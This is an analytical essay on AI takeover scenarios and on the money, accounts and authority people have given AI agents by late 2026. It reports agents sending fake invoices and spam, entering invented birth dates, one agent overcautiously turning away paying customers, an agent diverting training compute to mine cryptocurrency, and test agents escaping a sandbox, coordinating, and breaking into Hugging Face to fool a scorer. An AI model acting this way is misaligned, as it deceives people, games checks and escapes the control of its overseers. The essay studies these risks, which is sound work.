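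Competition between firms pushes even cautious owners to empower AIs, and it also affects which AIs survive. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes a scenario he calls speculative. In it, companies check their AIs' work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. Their instructions also become vaguer. A company that used to describe each advertisement in detail now just asks for a new campaign based on past successes. To let the AIs carry out their plans, the company gives them access to its bank accounts and lets them manage other AIs and decide whom to hire or fire.

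Some owners tell their AI not to break the law, while others tell it not to get caught. The second kind of AI has more options and will sometimes do better, so rivals copy it. Hendrycks argued that this amounts to natural selection and that it favours AIs that deceive people and seek power. The speed of selection depends on the number of generations, and software can have a new generation whenever someone edits a copy.

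A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the length of a generation matters. If 1% of AIs are willing to cheat, and cheating gives them a 2% advantage in each generation, they make up half of all AIs after about 232 generations. That would take 5,800 years with human generations of 25 years, but only about four and a half years with a new version every week.

Small pressures against cheating work just as well. If inspectors removed 3% of the cheating AIs in each generation, the cheats would slowly die out. Breeders and regulators interfere with selection all the time, and Hendrycks himself recommended careful design, limits on what AIs may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation. But the inspectors would have to keep finding the cheats, and the survivors would be the ones hardest to find.

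Hendrycks argues that the AIs' power would be hard to roll back because they would have made themselves part of power grids, financial systems and people's private lives. They might persuade their overseers that an off switch only makes them less reliable, or win sympathy and legal rights by seeming human. None of this deceit is necessary at the start, because a company opens the bank account knowingly, expecting to make money.

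### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI sought power. They expected existing trends and incentives to cause this, without any single great advance in AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces humans in these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people.

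In a hypothetical country, the government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half of all workers go on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue and has to listen. Later, automated firms pay most of the taxes, and taxes on wages supply only 5% of revenue. The same strike now costs the government 2.5% of its revenue. The workers have less leverage, even though they still have the right to strike and nobody has deceived them.

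*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weakness, because if progress stopped while a third of jobs still needed people, those workers could bring the country to a halt. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a single great leap, but many small steps would still have to add up to machines that replace almost everyone.

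The accounts differ most in whether anyone has to lie.

| Scenario | What people give | What stops them taking it back | Is deceit needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski's drift | Decisions | No human can make them any more | No |
| AI assistants | Trust and delegated authority | Users believe the AI, which later runs the organisation | Yes, from the start |
| New weapons | Little, perhaps access to a factory | Superior force | Probably, unless hacking is enough |
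| Christiano's whimper | The running of institutions | No agreement that anything is wrong; the cost of slowing down | It appears without a plan |
| Christiano's bang | Work in business, policing and defence | Too many capable systems, and no working substitute | Yes, until the collapse |
| Hendrycks's competing firms | Bank accounts, staff, control of other AIs | Rivals, and AIs built into essential services | Not at first |
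| Gradual disempowerment | Nearly every role that people fill | Institutions that no longer need people | No |

AIs need to deceive people unless people wouldn't object to their goals or can no longer do anything about them. So if people give AIs resources freely, early takeover scenarios can do without theft more easily than without lying.

### Handing over control on purpose

By late 2026, some people in AI apparently wanted humanity to deliberately give machines all its power, which Kaczynski had not predicted. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Williams, who opposes the idea, cites an estimate by one writer, Ruxandra Teslo, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Prominent people at AI companies reject the label,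 including Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who has done so publicly, though Williams doubts his sincerity.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports similar denials from the researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, but complains that the companies have no other workable plan for superintelligence. Mowshowitz also points out that anyone who lets an AI write code gives it some power to decide things. The dispute is about who has final authority. A deliberate handover would involve no theft, and it would involve deceit only if the AI were pretending to be something it wasn't, which would be the largest possible betrayal.

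### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that even the US president would be as helpless against them as an ordinary person is against the US military. This definition doesn't depend on how the AIs gained control. He put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development went ahead as fast as possible.

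The following week, Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. These are expert judgements, and he gave no formula for them. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking for himself.

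The causes are mostly the same as in 2019. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) summarises the problem he described in Toronto as one of incentives: training rewards AI for high scores, not for really helping people, and AI systems are learning to game the grading. This is the earlier idea that people get what they can measure. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that, apart from its timing, the new picture is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

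However, the takeover Christiano worried about in 2026 could happen much faster than the one in his 2019 account. His main short-term worry in 2026 was that AI increasingly does the work of developing AI, which could lead to a rapid intelligence explosion. In 2019 he had imagined AI spread widely through society, though he wrote that with fast enough progress his expectations would look more like the familiar "caricature", with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world. Christiano wrote the most influential slow scenario, but he now takes the fast one very seriously, and his warning is closer to Bostrom's four phases than to the whimper.

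Even in the fast version, a laboratory gives the AIs their first resources. When it automates its research, it gives them computing power, access to its code and influence over the training of their successors. In summarising the interview, Patel adds that humans might be unable to control even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre. If so, denying it a bank account would do little to keep it under control.

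In this version, Christiano worried more about theft by people than theft by AI. He told Patel that if laboratories built a very powerful AI and then held it back for safety, someone would quite likely steal or leak it, or the methods for building it. The laboratories would then find it hard to slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he therefore wanted developers to slow down immediately and build the means to slow down later. He meant that they should not train bigger and smarter models for now, and said he wasn't asking anyone to abandon AI.

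### How researchers sort the cases

By 2025 laws and company policies used the term "loss of control", but it had no agreed meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that definitions differ even on whether people could regain control. They proposed sorting cases by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on these two scales, using economic impact as a proxy for both, and used the results to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

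| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction |

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AIs either have enough resources, access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them by themselves. In this account, it doesn't matter much whether the AIs took their resources or were given them. Once society is in this state, any trigger, such as misalignment or a malfunction, could cause a loss of control, so even perfectly aligned AIs would leave some danger. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state eventually unless people manage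 that pressure well.

Most of their practical advice is about what to give an AI. Before deploying one, people should ask whether the setting is dangerous, such as the armed forces or the power supply, and which tools the job requires. They should then grant only the permissions needed for that job. The advice also includes a warning that future AIs might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

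Dependence on AI is hard to place in this scheme. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, and their method would not have handled it well anyway. In Christiano's "whimper" scenario, the economy grows while people lose control, so a scale based on economic damage would show no harm for years. If everyone is alive and comfortable but nobody can overrule the machines, the outcome is permanent but not obviously among the most severe.

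*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes this possibility as a separate category, gradual loss of control, in which many AIs are involved, nobody intends the harm, and small disruptions accumulate until some critical event. In its example, AI becomes capable and widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Much of the prevention would have to happen outside the AI companies, in how societies adopt AI and provide for people. Restricting a single AI's permissions would be a fairly weak defence, because each AI in the example may be doing exactly the job its owner gave it.

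### Owners, rivals and the police

One objection is that people would still own the companies an AI manages, and could sell their shares or replace the management. Christiano anticipated this in 2019 by distinguishing wealth on paper from effective control over resources. In his scenario, investors still "own" increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

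Shareholders already lose some control to human managers, and Christiano admitted that the early stages would look much like ordinary conflicts between owners and the people who work for them. Owners keep real power as long as they can tell good results from results that only look good, and can hire someone else. Ownership loses most of its value if every available manager, auditor and adviser is an AI with the same faults.

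Ownership might at least keep people fed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quoted, expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live. He thought governments could use taxes to prevent this and to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. This is a good answer to the fear of starvation provided the government remains accountable to people, which Kulveit and colleagues doubted.

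Another hope is that rival AI firms would keep one another in check. Each would have good commercial reasons to expose a competitor's dangerous product and could use its own AIs to look for one. According to Mowshowitz, Barak similarly hopes that well-behaved AIs will stay ahead of misaligned ones and help people monitor them, though Mowshowitz doesn't think this will succeed on the current path.

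Such checks work better when the AIs differ from one another. If five firms each have a 20% chance of building a misaligned AI, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five do so is about 1 in 3,000. If they all use the same flawed training method, that chance could be nearly 20%. Ngo and colleagues add that AIs might secretly cooperate when one is supposed to supervise another. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that once AIs can outthink humans, any system for catching influence-seeking AIs has to rely on AI too, and may itself come to seek influence.

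Competition is still a fairly good defence against betrayal by one AI, because a competitor could discover what that AI is hiding. It does little to stop people from becoming dependent on AI, since that can happen without any AI hiding anything. It even increases dependence by putting firms that keep people in charge at a disadvantage. Christiano warned in Toronto of a "race to the bottom among AI developers".

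Courts, police and armies would remain as well, and a government could order them to shut an AI down. In 2019 Christiano worried that people would automate these institutions too, leaving leaders with authority in name only. In 2026 he described a way for AIs to resist without robot soldiers. Gibbs reports that he thought an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government took drastic action, ordinary people might not know whether the problem was AI itself or a government or technology company abusing it.

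Confusion of this kind would be more likely to delay a government than to stop it, because police officers don't need the whole public to agree before they cut the power to a data centre. But a delay could be enough for people to lose control if the AI's abilities were growing quickly. Competition with another country might also make a government hold back. Christiano said one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome was that the United States would decide AI had become unsafe only after the technology had reached an adversary, and would then feel unable to stop while the other country continued.

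The police are least useful when people lose control by becoming dependent on AI. A court could order human officers to shut down the software that runs a country's hospitals and food deliveries, and they could do it the same afternoon. But hardly anyone would ask the court for that order unless someone had kept enough people in practice to do the work by hand.

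## What have people handed to AI agents so far?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or a bank account. The public got its first agents in the spring of 2023, with the ChatGPT plugins and a free program, Auto-GPT. Auto-GPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 to break a goal into steps and work through them with web access. Many people tried it soon after its release, but it often got stuck repeating itself. These early agents achieved so little that 2023 is better evidence of how willing people were to hand over access than of what happens when they do. By 2025 the models had improved enough for a few companies to give them real money.

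### From a vending machine to a shop

The longest series of trials comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of one of its announcements, the company has been asking for about two years when AI systems will be able to acquire resources by themselves in the real world. Andon Labs thinks well-supervised AI businesses could make goods cheaper, but worries that a misaligned AI could earn money and spend it on its own goals, as Bostrom's AI does in the covert phase.

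It began in late 2024 with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. Models at the time could barely carry out several actions in a row. One of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human score.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also let Andon Labs set up a real vending business in its office, an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic wanted to see whether a model could work for days or weeks without a person stepping in, and it considered a small office shop a good first test of an AI's ability "to manage and acquire economic resources". The first AI in charge gave goods away, turned down good deals and described itself as having a body. By late 2025, technews reports, the best models could run vending machines at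 a profit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the Anthropic business was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. He said of its performance after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Both accounts come from Andon Labs, which has an interest in the result.

By August 2025, AI agents were running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents made every business decision, including what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use. They couldn't fill the machines, so Andon Labs did it for a fee. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI needed one person it could pay or fool into doing some lab work. These agents instead bought human labour from Andon Labs, which had set them up in business and knew it was working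 for AIs.

In April 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes how Luna, the agent that manages the shop, chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees. According to Fortune, Andon Labs' agents have passed government labour inspections with no human making the decisions. But neither business was profitable by September, because rent and wages cost far more than running a vending machine.

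### $300 and an unlocked computer

Andon Labs' first agents were mostly just bad at business. Bottleneck Labs, another company that runs such experiments, had more serious trouble with its agents in the summer of 2026. It first gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol a working iPhone app, a Mac with administrator rights, an email address and $350, and told it to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours.

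Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the agent spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise, while bot detectors and login errors repeatedly blocked it. It then arranged to spend $99.50 on a campaign that recruited 50 testers and gave them an incentive to buy the app. It also sent many emails to people who had tried the app, and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing.

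One person did help. The agent wrote to Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and asked whether it could promote the app on the group's forum. He agreed. When a bot filter stopped the agent from posting, it asked him to post for it, and he agreed to that too. Roberts is a modest real-life counterpart to Yudkowsky's helper, but the agent neither paid nor threatened him.

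Bottleneck Labs then repeated the experiment with seven models from different companies, giving each one 72 hours. Each agent received an unlocked Mac mini, web browsing tools, an email address, a bank account containing $300, and a Stripe account for charging customers (Bottleneck Labs, *7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

The agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one of them paid itself. They spent about $360 of their $2,100, and running the models cost Bottleneck Labs roughly another $2,800. Most chose to sleep more than half the time, and Meta's Muse model slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

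The worst misconduct came from two of the agents that stayed active. One ran on Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. This agent collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from public threads on the website Hacker News and emailed them to offer a paid résumé-rewriting service. Several recipients told it to stop. One started a public thread to ask whether anyone else was getting the spam, and complained of about three emails a day.

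The other ran on Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and sold automated checks of public software projects. It sent the owners free reports they hadn't asked for. When its email provider limited how much it could send, it bought a subscription from a second provider, which also blocked it. It then noticed that Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, so an invoice would get through when an ordinary advertisement wouldn't. It sent strangers 50 invoices for a deeper check, priced from $49 to $599 and totaling $12,350. In its reasoning log, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". The Grok agent tried the same trick, billing another $81.

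Bottleneck Labs calls these invoices fake because they charged people for work that nobody had ordered and the agent had not done. The Qwen agent had billed strangers about 41 times its starting money. The average invoice was $247, so one person paying without checking would have nearly doubled the agent's capital.

This case involves both receiving and taking. Without breaking into anything, the agent used the Stripe account its owner had given it to try to get money from people who owed it nothing. The limits on its email did not help much, because the agent had another tool that could do the same job.

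The Qwen agent's owner had asked for as much money as possible, and the agent pursued that goal by dishonest means. As far as anyone can tell, it had no hidden purpose for the money. It was easy to catch, but strangers noticed the problem before the people who were supposed to be in charge of the agent. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run when complaints about the spam began to arrive, and cancelled all the invoices.

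### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs ran a larger and stricter trial on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, or $15,000 in all. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business had its own American bank account and debit card. The agent running it could charge customers through Stripe, put up a website, browse the web, send email and start other agents to work under it. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and selling anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot, and they required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

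All fifteen businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the sales and losses for each one, and Faisal adds the revenue.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

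Astra came first because it spent the least. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, adds that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and it applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

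Claude was the only model that sold steadily. Its funeral programme business brought in $338, more than any other, but also lost the most because of its advertising costs. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At the human rate, with the same prices and advertising, Claude's revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698. Its five businesses would have lost about $70 in total, if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill. That supports Andon Labs' view that the models are close to running a profitable business, although the figures leave out the cost of running the models.

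They were much closer in simulation. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, finished the year with an average of about $15,500 on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a newer version of the simulated vending business. In a simulated year, an agent has more time to recover from mistakes than in three real days, and it doesn't have to persuade real strangers to click on an advertisement.

The misconduct in this trial was mild. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude refused to enter a false birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity". The rule against unsolicited messages probably helps explain the lack of spam, but the two experiments also used different models, so they don't show how much difference the rule made.

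Neon was also the most independent of the three agents and did tasks itself that the others passed to a human. Astra asked for human help 21 times, although the agents were meant to manage without it. An owner who wanted an agent that never asked for help would have preferred Neon, which made up birth dates. Hendrycks expected competition to favour agents like Neon, but here Neon lost the most money and the most cautious agent lost the least. This result doesn't settle the question, because the test lasted only three days and nobody in the market made a profit, so almost any spending looked like a mistake.

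### Customers who try, and banks that refuse

Companies that study agents have a professional reason to give them money, so ordinary customers are a better guide to how far voluntary handovers might spread. *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026) reported in September that some people had agents managing real money. The delivery company DoorDash reportedly had 20,000 American iPhone users for an agent that takes orders by text message (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram ads, MBI argues*).

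Meta then released Muse to the public as a personal agent. Two of the largest American financial companies limited what agents could do with customers' accounts before it was clear whether people would let Muse into them. McKay (2026) reported in October, in *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*, that the brokerage Charles Schwab had blocked Muse from moving its clients' money and that the bank JPMorgan Chase had banned outside agents from its retail customers' accounts.

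Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that neither the firm nor the client could control what Muse did, and asked who would be liable if something went wrong. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that outside agents were too risky for clients and the bank, and that there could be thousands of "rogue agents". One would expect these reasons from large companies with a lot to lose, and Sotala accepted in 2016 that such companies might hold back.

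Wurster also said he receives a weekly report on how often Schwab has blocked clients from using one of the big agents, and that the figure is "in the tens and twenties". Even 20 blocked attempts a week would be only about 1,000 a year, at a company with tens of millions of accounts. Wurster concluded that people love AI but aren't yet willing to turn their financial accounts over to it.

This is the best evidence against the idea that people will hand everything over as soon as they can, but it has weaknesses. The report counts only the agents that Schwab detected. Clients who had heard that Schwab blocks agents had no reason to try, and Muse was new. Schwab also has a competing assistant, Charley, which so far handles only administrative and informational tasks. Still, if millions of people had been eager to give Muse their passwords, one would expect well over 20 a week to try.

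Schwab does plan to let clients connect outside models through a channel it controls, so that the models can look at balances and do research but not move money. Wurster added that a growing group of clients already trade with the help of language models, which can submit requests only through systems where Schwab can check them. He called it "a leap too far" to let agents make decisions without human approval. This kind of arrangement gives customers much of the convenience of an agent without letting it control their money, a middle course that was missing from the old debate about boxing AI.

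The refusals also show that a gift may need a third party's consent. Early writers mostly considered the AI and its makers, and Sotala considered the makers and users who might set it free. A client may want Muse to manage an account, but the agent can't do so unless the bank allows it. Amazon has similar control over its shop, and Rijo reports that it blocks Muse too. Such refusals can stop many customers at once, regardless of what they want.

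A company's refusal to give AI agents accounts is less effective if a competitor will provide them. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trials had ordinary accounts with Meow, a financial start-up that let software control them directly, so a customer determined to give an agent a bank account can evidently find one. The agent in the first trial had trouble spending its money because Meow's card system was broken, not because Meow had refused.

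### Putting an AI in charge of a company

In one of the most ambitious plans, the start-up Skyfall AI announced in July 2026 that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run it. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Humans would keep only the legal duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up the bank account and filing taxes. Skyfall hopes to double the company's revenue in six months and says it will publish any failures. This would be a small version of Sotala's example of an AI in charge of a corporation, but in July it was still a plan.

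Some earlier announcements were partly for show. The Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft gave an AI called Tang Yu the title of rotating chief executive, but the title matters less than whether the system can spend money or sign contracts without someone else's approval. In November 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted his company to be the first big firm run by an AI, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). That would be a much larger handover, but Altman was only describing an ambition.

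Delaware may soon give such handovers a legal form. Other states often pay attention to its company law because more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 companies are registered there. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage without routine human supervision. The company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Salib and Goldstein proposed similar rights for AIs themselves, but under the bill the rights would belong to a company with a human or corporate owner.

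Each AIC would have exactly one owner, whom the draft calls its member. The member may be another company, though reports often describe it as one human behind the AI. The draft's test programme accepts only organisations, so a person taking part alone would first have to set up an ordinary company. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, which prevents the simplest chains of AI companies owning each other.

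The draft contains many safeguards. The applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to shut the agent down. The agent must record everything it does, and the company must tell the people it deals with that it is a temporary test and that the state does not endorse it. Banking is prohibited. Each test can last up to 24 months, and the programme ends after 30. Delaware's Secretary of State can suspend a company immediately if she has reasonable grounds to think it is breaking the law or harming the state's residents.

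Existing law may let an owner put an AI in charge of a company and then withdraw, whereas the draft would at least require somebody to remain responsible. John Nay, who runs the AI compliance software company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, make this case for the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and that if the United States doesn't offer them a legal structure that keeps them accountable, they will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would oversee the programme and that Norm Ai is helping to build it.

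Their argument about offshore business is a version of the competitive pressure Sotala described, with governments in place of companies. Delaware News, the state's official news service, quotes a senator who said the project would put Delaware ahead of other states. According to TechSpot, taxes and fees from companies supply roughly a third of Delaware's revenue, more than $2 billion a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez has mentioned the fees that new AICs could bring in. Spotlight Delaware reported that Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" when the investor Mark Cuban wrote online in April that some state should let people form companies with an AI agent.

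Critics mostly object to the protection for owners. An owner who kept the company adequately funded would generally not be liable for its debts, except in cases such as fraud, deliberate lawbreaking or business outside the company's stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found this too generous. If an AI could do far more damage than its company could pay for, the owner would have the same reason to take risks as a start-up with few assets. However, the draft also requires the owner to add capital whenever the company's debts exceed its assets, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this requirement could make the owner pay for much of the damage, and it isn't obvious how it fits with the limit on liability.

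In October James Comer, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the plan and warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting it. Patibanda-Sanchez had told a state commission that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer", according to Government Technology. Quinn reports that on 19 November the proposal was still a draft and had not been introduced in the state legislature. TechSpot says that it will probably be introduced in 2027, and the bill would then need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. Argentina is further along. Its president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a draft law for AI-operated companies in May, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026).

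### Which grants could people take back?

Most of these grants were small, and the giver could end them the same day. The trials and plans differ a good deal in how long they are meant to last.

| Case | What the AI gets | For how long | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | $300 each, a computer, a Stripe account | 72 hours | Bottleneck Labs, which halted two early |
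| Andon Labs' fifteen businesses | $1,000 each, a bank account, a card | 77 hours | Andon Labs |
| The San Francisco shop | Stock, prices, hiring | Open-ended, since April 2026 | Andon Labs |
| Skyfall's plan | A company worth up to $1 million | Six months to reach its target | Skyfall, as the owner |
| Delaware's draft | The management of a company | Up to 24 months | The owner or the state |

In every case so far, the owner could withdraw the authority given to the agent. Sotala was right that people would give AIs money and the power to hire, and they did so while the models were still losing money. But we can learn little from a $300 experiment about whether a large company would give an AI its whole treasury, because a company can afford to risk $300 out of curiosity. None of these trials covers the case that worries Christiano most, in which a laboratory gives agents its computing power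 and code.

Ending a grant also doesn't undo what the agent has done with it. Bottleneck Labs could cancel the invoices, but it couldn't take back 2,797 emails. The shop is harder to shut down than the short trials because other people have come to depend on it. If Andon Labs dismissed Luna, somebody would have to manage the employees Luna had hired, or let them go. For one shop this would be a nuisance. A business with thousands of employees and customers would be much harder to stop, even if the owner kept every legal right to do so.

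DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon intends to bring its drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, and that an internal memo from 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for starting work. A military command has its own staff and budget and usually lasts for decades, so the plan is good evidence that the armed forces mean to rely on autonomous drones for a long time. It is much weaker evidence that they will stop asking a person before each strike, because an autonomous drone may only steer itself or may also choose what to attack, and the plan doesn't settle how much the drones will decide.

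Delaware's test would be temporary, but its draft gives an AIC "perpetual duration" unless another law limits it. For now, the test programme sets that limit. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want the results to help lawmakers decide what to do afterwards, so the legislature could later keep the new type of company and drop the deadline.

Andon Labs has begun to offer outsiders Pion, its system for running AI businesses, through a waiting list. Customers can give an agent an existing business or a new idea, along with email, a phone and a bank account. The company admits that many AI businesses running unattended would cause more accidents, and says that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. A 77-hour trial ends automatically, but someone has to shut down a forgotten business that still has money in its account.

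## Have AI systems taken what they were not given?

The closest the agents with bank accounts came to stealing money was sending fake invoices. More serious cases come from training runs and safety tests, in which agents took computing power, data and passwords that nobody had given them. The organisations that ran these agents reported the cases themselves.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

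The most literal example of an AI taking resources is ROME, a research agent that a team at Alibaba trained to write software and do other multi-step tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' paper, reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation.

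The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations kept returning in different training runs, and they coincided with the agent using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had diverted some of the processors provided for its training to mining, which raised the team's costs and exposed it to legal trouble. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The agent had not been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

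ROME used computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Computing power and money would both help Omohundro's chess robot win games, but they served no clear purpose for ROME. Its developers call the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training. The phrase is odd because an instrumental action serves a goal and a side effect doesn't. Cryptocurrency doesn't help an agent fix a bug unless the agent can spend it, and the developers don't describe any attempt to do so. They also don't quote any reasoning by the agent that would explain the mining. ROME had learned from about a million public software projects, so it may just have been imitating something people do with powerful servers. If so, an agent can take resources without having any use for them, which Omohundro's argument doesn't cover.

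### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger case followed in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company didn't know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into software through a specific weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and on a more capable research model that it never intended to release.

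*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their report.

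They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Many had impossible tasks because the weakness they had to use didn't let anyone in. One of these agents, looking for a way to cheat, began leaving messages where others could read them. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

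OpenAI said in its first statement that the models were after test solutions and took some from Hugging Face's database. But Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI concluded that they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

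The agents gained access to data, credentials and computing power. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of the credentials its services use, though it found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. OpenAI added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its messaging system. They had also taken over a computing environment that someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base. In OpenAI's own network, agents gained full control of a research cluster. Neither company mentions stolen money, but the agents obtained much of what Bostrom's AI collects during its covert preparation.

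### Which safeguards were missing?

OpenAI had confined the agents to a closed environment with no direct internet access and had tested that environment beforehand. The agents got out through flaws nobody had known about.

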